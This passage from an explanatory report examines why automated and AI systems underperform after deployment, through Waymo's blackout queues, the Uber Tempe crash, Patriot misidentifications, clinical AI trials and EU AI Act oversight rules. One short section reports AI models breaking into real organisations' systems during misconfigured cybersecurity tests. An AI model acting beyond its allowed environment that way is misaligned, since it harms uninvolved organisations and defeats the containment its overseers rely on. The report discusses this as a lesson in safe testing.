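A queue of requests for remote help can take a fleet from normal service to gridlock even when no car is broken and no member of staff makes a mistake. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company has 800 cars on the road and 20 remote staff, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can answer 40 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours. The fleet makes about 400 requests an hour, which take 200 minutes of staff time, so on average three or four of the 20 staff are busy. During a blackout, each car asks for help after every five minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for a free staff member, the fleet would make about 145 requests a minute. The staff can answer only 40 a minute, so a queue forms and all 20 are busy continuously.

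The 800 cars now share 40 answers a minute, which gives each car one answer every 20 minutes. A car spends five of those minutes driving and half a minute getting its answer, so it waits for the other 14.5. The number of cars standing still follows from Little's law, a basic result in the mathematics of queues:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here *L* is the average number of cars stopped, *λ* is the rate at which cars stop, and *W* is the average time each stays stopped. Cars stop at the same rate as staff release them, 40 a minute, and stay stopped for 15 minutes, so an average of 600 are stopped at any moment.

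| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| **Driving time between requests** | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| **Staff busy, of 20** | 3 or 4 | 20 |
| **Wait before an answer begins** | almost none | 14.5 minutes |
| **Cars standing still, of 800** | 3 or 4 | 600 |

Staff can keep up until each car requests help about six times as often as usual, or roughly once every 20 minutes. Beyond that point, the wait grows quickly. A manager who saw 16 of the 20 staff idle on an ordinary day might well decide that the company needs fewer. This is the kind of saving Rasmussen had in mind, because the harm would not show until the next blackout.

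Hiring enough staff to keep up would be expensive. It would take at least 73 people, and doubling the staff to 40 would still leave 400 cars standing. Taking cars off the road works better. While all the staff are busy, only 200 cars are moving at any time, however many the company has sent out, so each car it withdraws means one fewer stopped on the road. With about 220 cars, the queue would disappear. The company could also reduce the number of questions the cars send. At a quarter of the current rate, 20 staff could just about handle all 800 cars.

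The example's ratio of 40 cars to each member of staff is close to the real one. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. The real backlog was much milder than the invented one, at least partly because most of those cars were in places that still had power. But a real queue can be worse in other ways. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so staff might have to free certain cars before others could move. A company that treats each car separately, or sorts its requests badly, could then have longer delays than a staff shortage alone would cause.

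### What the auditors had checked

A month before the blackout, Waymo (2025) announced that it was the first company in its field to complete independent audits of its remote assistance and its safety case programme. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, carried out the audits.

TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo trained its remote assistance staff and carried out its practices, and spent several days on site watching the staff work. It confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry consortium's guidance on remote assistance. It also reviewed how Waymo makes claims, gathers evidence and manages the process in its safety case programme, and found that this met an international standard. It had evaluated Waymo's programme for first responders earlier.

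In the announcement, Waymo reports no test of how the staff would cope if hundreds of cars requested help at once, and no limit on how long a car might wait. TÜV SÜD may have looked at this without Waymo reporting it. But by watching trained people answer questions well for several days, auditors could assess each answer accurately and still not discover that there were too few staff for such a surge. An inspector at the invented company would likewise find requests answered in 30 seconds and most of the staff free.

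### Software or management?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

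Waymo largely agreed about the mechanism, though it called the outage a unique challenge. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. *Fortune* reported that Waymo was on course for more than 14 million rides in 2025, over three times as many as the year before. A rule that creates little work with a small fleet can overwhelm the staff of a large one. Unlike the drift that Rasmussen described, in which people's practice changes, this problem arose because the operation grew while the practice stayed the same.

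CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported instead that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. This may have happened to some cars, but Waymo reported slow responses to an unusual number of requests, which implies that most requests were getting through. Waymo also had little reason to invent an explanation that blamed its own staffing and rules.

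Koopman's judgement fits the main cause, but it understates the cars' part in the failure. Their software determined when to ask for help and where to wait, and some blocked traffic while they waited. Smith argued that a car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as Level 4, because a Level 4 car is meant to reach a safe state without help. If the cars had pulled over before asking, the same backlog would have left them parked at the roadside instead of blocking traffic. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that the cars could have avoided the jams if Waymo had let them proceed without the check. That would have kept traffic moving, but the cars would have crossed junctions without the check at a time when crossing was more dangerous than usual.

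Waymo changed both the software and the operation. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. An internal alert also goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, which gives the company a chance to withdraw cars sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. It did not say how many staff it had added for emergencies, so outsiders cannot tell how many more people are available to answer the cars' requests.

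The city had some warning that the hotline could fail. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls to it, lasting 38 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. This could be normalised deviance if Waymo's managers reviewed the failure and decided to accept it. No public evidence shows whether they did, and they may have overlooked it.

Two later events suggest that the fix for dark signals did not solve the broader problem. On 4 July 2026, cars stopped in traffic lanes among the crowds at the city's fireworks. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Lurie then asked the state for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach, while Waymo pointed to the World Cup matches and other large events it had served successfully. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports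 that Waymo paused its service in the city in November after several cars caused jams on flooded streets. Neither report attributes these problems to a shortage of remote staff, so they may be failures of the cars more than of the organisation. But in each case many cars met the same difficulty at once, which tests of one car at a time do not cover.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the system, which nobody had verified, and relied on a human operator in the driving seat to catch its mistakes. The crash is therefore evidence of how a company can undermine the safeguards around a machine it expects to fail.

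The software had serious faults. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 45 mph. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. Fortune (2019) quotes the finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In effect, Uber's engineers had assumed that people cross only at crossings. Herzberg was about 115 metres from the nearest one. Decorative brickwork on the central reservation beside her looked like a footpath, though signs prohibited crossing.

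The software detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to leave the response to the operator. She was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the collision. A car at 45 mph covers about 80 metres in four seconds and can stop in roughly 30 metres when braking hard on a dry road. If Uber was right, the revised software alone would have prevented the death. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

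Other safeguards could have helped as well, and most of them depended on the company.

| Safeguard | Its state on the night | Where the weakness lay |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection by Uber's software** | Saw the pedestrian but did not predict her path | Software |
| **Emergency braking by Uber's software** | Ruled out if it could not prevent the crash | Design decision |
| **Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking** | Inactive during automated driving | Design decision |
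| **The operator** | Watching her phone | Operator, and Uber's supervision of her |
| **A second operator** | Absent, because Uber had abolished the post | Staffing decision |
| **Checks of the in-car video** | Possible, but rarely done | Management |

The staffing decision fits Rasmussen's account closely. Uber had given operators a tablet that simplified monitoring the system, which made one person seem enough. But the remaining operator had more to do than before, and no colleague to notice if she picked up her phone. Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, so managers were unlikely to learn that attention was slipping. The operator was on her second lap of a fixed route, 19 minutes into a drive in which the car did nearly everything. People are bad at this kind of monitoring, as Bainbridge had warned 35 years earlier.

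The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, probably while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the organisation. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and later charged the operator.

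The NTSB's case against Uber's safety culture rests on specific decisions that Uber reversed after the crash. This makes the case stronger than the label, because "safety culture" is a vague term that investigators can apply to almost any company that has had an accident. Uber made three changes that did not require a better self-driving system: it restored the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

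### The Patriot shootings

In Tempe the company relied on a person who was not watching. The American army had the opposite problem in Iraq in 2003, when crews monitoring the Patriot air-defence system trusted its output. Patriot uses radar to track and classify aircraft and missiles, and can launch its own missiles either automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April a Patriot missile destroyed an American F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot.

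The first case involved technical faults. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they had to cover many kinds of missile from around the world. The Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had also probably failed.

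These faults led to deaths because of how the army had deployed and trained the crew. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't get information about the wider airspace from other units. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had focused on recognising general threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

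In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and concluded that operating it largely automatically, with crews who trusted the software, suited heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Crews in Iraq therefore needed to check classifications that they could have trusted immediately in the heavy attacks the army had trained for.

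The panel also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had been determined enough to fix it. This is closer to the normalisation of deviance than anything known about the San Francisco blackout, because the army kept using the equipment even though the same fault kept appearing. The Patriot system itself was therefore flawed, as the 737 MAX was, and its users were not solely to blame. Better identification equipment could have saved the aircraft, and so could a crew that had working communications and habitually questioned the display.

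### When the test itself causes the harm

Organisations can also set up a test incorrectly. In July 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The tests should have confined the models to artificial environments, but these were misconfigured and let the models reach real systems.

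Such a test is safe only if the people who set it up have isolated it properly. That depends on the organisation, and the test does not measure it. The models' behaviour also contributed, since a more cautious system might have recognised that it had reached a real target and stopped. But a company runs these tests to find out how a model behaves, so it cannot rely on the model's good behaviour to keep the test contained. It has to check the isolation separately before the test begins, just as Uber needed to know that someone was watching the road before it sent out a car it expected to make mistakes.

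## Why do results from trials fail to carry over to a new clinic?

Hospitals and screening programmes keep records on thousands of patients, so researchers can compare a medical AI system's accuracy before a clinic installed it with what happened afterwards. A system that did well in a trial may do worse in a new clinic because the patients or equipment are different, the clinic organises its work differently, or its doctors and nurses change their behaviour once the system is there. These causes need different remedies, since a more accurate model won't shorten a patient's journey to a specialist or make up for practice a doctor has missed.

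Results also depend on who makes the decision. Most medical AI systems advise a clinician, but a few give a result that no specialist checks.

| System | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Epic Sepsis Model** | An alert that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis | Doctors and nurses |
| **Detection software for colonoscopy** | A box around a possible growth on the live video | The doctor |
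| **Transpara, for breast screening** | A risk score, and marks on suspicious areas | One or two radiologists |
| **Google's eye-screening system** | A recommendation on whether to refer the patient | Clinic staff, with specialists checking each image in the accuracy study |
| **LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, for eye screening** | A result that the patient does or does not need a specialist | The system |

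In the Swedish trial of Transpara, the radiologists made the diagnosis, but the software's score determined whether one or two of them looked at the images.

### Different patients and equipment

Even a test that is equally accurate everywhere gives different results in different clinics. Let *s* be its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom it detects, and *c* its specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears. If a share *p* of the clinic's patients have the disease, the share of positive results that are correct is

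$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. LumineticsCore had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in its main trial. With those figures, 70% of positive results are correct in a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only 33% are correct in a clinic where 5% have it. About two in three patients the second clinic refers to specialists will therefore not need the visit.

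Accuracy can also change from one hospital to the next, as it did with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical-records software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test on 38,455 hospital stays in one health system. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

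The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. With its specificity of 83%, these figures imply that it raised an alert in about 18% of stays, or roughly 6,900. About 830 of those stays involved sepsis, and the model raised no alert for about 1,700 other sepsis cases.

The model itself was weak, so the change of hospital does not fully explain its poor results. Its predictors included antibiotics, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites independent tests of the first version with AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83.

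In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). It performed better than the first version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84, but the sites still differed. To catch 60% of cases, the University of Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, and Emory Healthcare needed 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

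Eye-screening products vary too, even on the same patients. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes an English comparison of eight systems cleared for sale in Europe. Researchers ran them on about 200,000 routine screening visits. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, depending on the system. Across the national programme, the best system would spare human graders from reviewing 77% of visits and the worst only 26%. A clinic cannot tell from a product's clearance alone which of these results to expect.

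### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, which can cause blindness if doctors do not catch it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients and 200 retinal specialists when Google tried its screening system there. Nurses had been photographing patients' eyes and sending the pictures to a specialist, a process that could take up to ten weeks. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), the system detected signs of disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

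In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans and set it to reject images below a certain quality. It rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' images.

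The system relied on good photographs, so it checked each one and rejected poor ones. This prevented diagnoses from blurred pictures, but staff told patients whose images were rejected to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes wasted time retaking it.

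The system also needed an internet connection. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one picture per eye, uploading alone would limit a clinic to 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

The tool helped some nurses a great deal. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. Beede and colleagues found that others hoped its results would back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss. Interviews at 11 clinics are good evidence of what can go wrong, but they cannot show how much each problem reduced the benefit to patients.

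The system's accuracy did carry over to Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) analysed 7,651 patients whom Thai clinics screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate for disease that threatened sight, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. But clinics referred 31.5% of patients, because of eye disease, poor eyesight or unusable images. If Thailand met its goal of screening 60% of people with diabetes each year, and 31.5% of those screened needed referral, its 200 retinal specialists would each receive about 4,250 patients a year, or 17 every working day.

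Part of the problem was technical, since better lighting or a model that tolerates poorer images would reduce the number of rejected images. Google's team also considered letting nurses use their own judgement in borderline cases. Google has since said that the model has supported more than 600,000 screenings around the world. Clinics therefore found ways to use it, but the figure doesn't measure how many patients received treatment in time.

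### Alert fatigue and automation bias

A hospital can install an accurate system and still benefit little from it if staff stop responding after too many false alarms, a problem clinicians call alert fatigue. With the second Epic model, hospitals would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. If each alert took three minutes to check, staff would spend one to two hours finding each case. That could be well worth doing for a life-threatening illness, but only if the ward has enough staff time.

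Many alerts concern the same patient, because the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes. If each patient is counted once over the whole stay, staff would check four to eight people for each one with sepsis. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. They counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded, so their study shows that the alerts could cause fatigue but not whether they did.

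Staff who do respond to alerts can make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study used those orders to identify patients with sepsis. If the doctor orders them unnecessarily, a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates at the four sites stayed close to their earlier levels, so this probably did not distort the results much. The study did not test whether the model saved lives.

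Clinicians can also follow a system too closely. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The most experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

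AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments included far more AI errors than would normally occur in a clinic, so they show how readers may respond to an error, but not how often AI leads them to miss a cancer in practice.

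### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, detection software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had access to such software performed without it.

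A study examined records from four Polish centres for the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Nineteen experienced doctors had performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI, 795 before and 648 after. The share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the whole drop, then in about one in 17 patients, doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found.

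The study's design cannot establish that cause. Nobody randomly assigned doctors or patients, and with only three months of data on either side, a seasonal change could have affected the result. Patients who still had an unaided examination after the centres got AI may also have differed from earlier ones. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several differences, but they could adjust only for what the records contained.

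*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres, because the national register records this without waiting for laboratory results.

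| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. Neither group's results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI use. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

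That explanation is plausible, but the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI, and some of them performed few examinations in the last phase.

For trainees, the effect may even be positive. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, a retrospective study, that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors, too few to settle the matter.

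The immediate benefit of AI also varies from place to place. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial of 795 patients that used the same product as in Norway. The software significantly helped experienced doctors but not less experienced ones, the opposite of the Norwegian pattern. Comparisons between small groups of doctors are unreliable, so a hospital should not use either result to decide which doctors get the software.

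### Why clinics may not use an eye test that works

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore. It was the first system the FDA allowed to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the images. A trained assistant photographs the eyes, and the system determines whether the patient needs to see a specialist. The sensitivity and specificity given earlier come from its trial of 900 patients in primary care.

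The potential benefit of AI eye tests is large, because fewer than two-thirds of American adults with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which everyone offered an AI test at the clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Much of the difference came from testing patients at the clinic they were already visiting.

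A clinic still has to pay for the test. Suppose the camera and staff cost $12,000 a year, and the clinic keeps $20 from each examination after paying for the software. It needs 600 examinations a year to break even, and a small practice that performs 200 will lose $8,000. The patient keeps their sight and an insurer may avoid later costs, but the clinic earns no money from either benefit.

Different payment rules can change this calculation. Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital network, introduced a rival autonomous system called EyeArt in its primary care clinics. According to Ophthalmology Times' *AI screening system increases adherence*, more patients then had their annual eye examination, and the network expected higher payments under contracts that reward quality of care.

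Staffing matters because the system depends on whoever takes the photographs. In MDedge's report on a study of AI eye screening, one expert called unusable photographs a "fixable" problem, but said that photographers needed monitoring as well as initial training. A practice with high turnover among its assistants has to keep paying for both.

Attendance at follow-up appointments can matter more than the accuracy of the test. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with retinopathy, the clinic refers 20 to a specialist because their photographs are unusable. A system with 87.2% sensitivity detects about 70 of the other 80, so the clinic refers 90 people in total. If half of them attend, 45 reach a specialist. Raising the sensitivity to 95% would increase that number to 48, while raising attendance to 80% would increase it to 72.

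Retinal Physician lists payment, operator training, image quality and links to medical records as the main practical barriers. For example, a doctor who believes the trial results may still be unable to afford the camera. The evidence does not measure how much each barrier reduced use.

Patients' attitudes to automation may depend on the setting. Beede said that Thai patients cared more about their experience at the clinic than about whether a person or an AI system read their images. By contrast, *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) reports that 53 people who tried a prototype for managing medicines at home trusted the fully automatic version less than versions that let them confirm or undo its actions. Screening happens once a year in a clinic, whereas a medication system would monitor someone's daily routine.

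### Why AI-supported breast screening worked in Sweden

The strongest evidence that an advisory system can succeed in routine care comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with or without AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, according to Lund University. In the AI group, software called Transpara marked suspicious areas and scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

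Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the number of readings by 44%. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% in both groups. The remaining concern was that radiologists might miss more dangerous cancers if they read fewer images.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group. ecancer presented this as a 12% reduction in *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, but chance could explain the difference. The result does support the weaker claim that AI was not much worse,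 because the confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, and the researchers had set the limit at a 20% increase.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, mostly because screening found more cancers. It would have risen to about 78% even if interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment for cancers that would never have done harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, favours the first possibility because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. MASAI cannot confirm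 this because it did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

The way the trial was organised may explain its success. Sweden already had a screening programme that invited women, took the images and recalled women with suspicious findings, so the software did not depend on a busy nurse with an unfamiliar camera. A radiologist still read every examination and could quickly check any area the software had marked. The software replaced only the second reading, mainly where one was least likely to help. The 44% reduction implies that about one examination in nine still had two readers.

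*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* shows why this division of labour could work. In Norwegian screening records, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. It also gave that score to 45.0% of interval cancers, so some cancers that radiologists had passed over might have been detectable. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers. A programme that installs the update will therefore divide its cases differently than the trial did.

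MASAI tested the software and the reading arrangement together, in one country, so its results cannot show which feature mattered most. Other arrangements also look promising. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and cases with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed them. This detected more cancers than conventional reading and protected the radiologists' initial judgement from automation bias, but each mammogram still needed two readings.

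### What carries over between advice and autonomous decisions

A trial of an advisory system measures the clinician and the machine together, so MASAI does not show that Transpara could screen women alone. In the Norwegian records, 12.9% of the cancers found by screening scored below 10. A radiologist working under the MASAI rules might have caught those cancers, but a system that cleared every woman with a score below 10 would have missed them.

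A model's accuracy does not by itself show that it will help a doctor. Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, and those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4, and the trial used written cases rather than patients, but a more accurate model would not necessarily close the gap between its own score and that of the doctors using it. Sánchez suggests that doctors can easily check a mark on an image, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, though the trial did not test this explanation.

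The lessons about images and referrals apply to both kinds of system, because each needs usable photographs and specialists with time to see the patients it flags. Automation bias matters less when nobody reads the image after the machine, but then nobody can correct the machine's mistakes. At the sensitivity measured in its trial, LumineticsCore would miss about one in eight patients with the disease it screens for, and those patients would leave the clinic believing their eyes were healthy.

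Some programmes combine the two approaches. *AI-human hybrid workflow enhances teleophthalmology for the detection of diabetic retinopathy* evaluated an arrangement in which IDx-DR cleared patients alone and human experts assessed those it would have referred. This can save healthy people an unnecessary journey, but experts who see only the positive results cannot find patients the system wrongly cleared. In an English evaluation, human graders therefore also checked a random 10% of negative results. This can show how often a system misses disease, but graders will still not check the results of about nine in ten of the patients it misses.

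## Do laws on human oversight and liability make autonomous systems safer?

A hospital that lets a program clear patients without a specialist has decided for itself how much checking the program needs. Legislators and courts increasingly take part in such decisions. A statute can require a person to monitor a system, liability law determines who pays when the system injures someone, and advertising law limits what the seller may claim about it. These rules can change how people use a system even if its maker doesn't change it. The main rules are new or have yet to take effect, so lawmakers have mostly had to argue, rather than show, that they will prevent injuries.

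### What Article 14 requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to reduce the risks of intended use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a provider cannot plan only for users who follow the instructions. The provider may build the safeguards into the system or specify safeguards to be carried out by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

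The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. Earlier findings suggest how hard each item will be.

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **14(4)(a)** | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | People watch poorly when faults are rare |
| **14(4)(b)** | Remain aware of automation bias | Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes and followed it anyway |
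| **14(4)(c)** | Interpret the output correctly | An output may give no sign of what it leaves out |
| **14(4)(d)** | Decide not to use the system, or override it | People who know less than the system may overrule it when it is right |
| **14(4)(e)** | Stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A car that halts in a traffic lane may block an ambulance |

The clause on automation bias requires only that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of this bias, which a page in the manual might arguably achieve. It sets no limit on how many errors they may miss. The article can be read more strictly, because its opening paragraph requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. A provider could hardly claim to have met that requirement if its own trials showed overseers missing most of the system's errors. But the article does not explicitly require such trials.

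Technical standards could supply the missing detail. Under the Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one such standard, on quality management.

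Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts 40% of false matches. If their errors are independent, 16% get past both, but if both defer to the same confidence score, the figure could stay near 40%. EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

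Deployers must still ensure that the people who oversee high-risk systems are competent, as Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes. But the Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, weakened a more general duty to train staff who work with AI. Organisations used to have to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any specific level in any individual, according to the new text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

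### Which systems Article 14 covers, and from when

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and the pricing of life and health insurance. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts.

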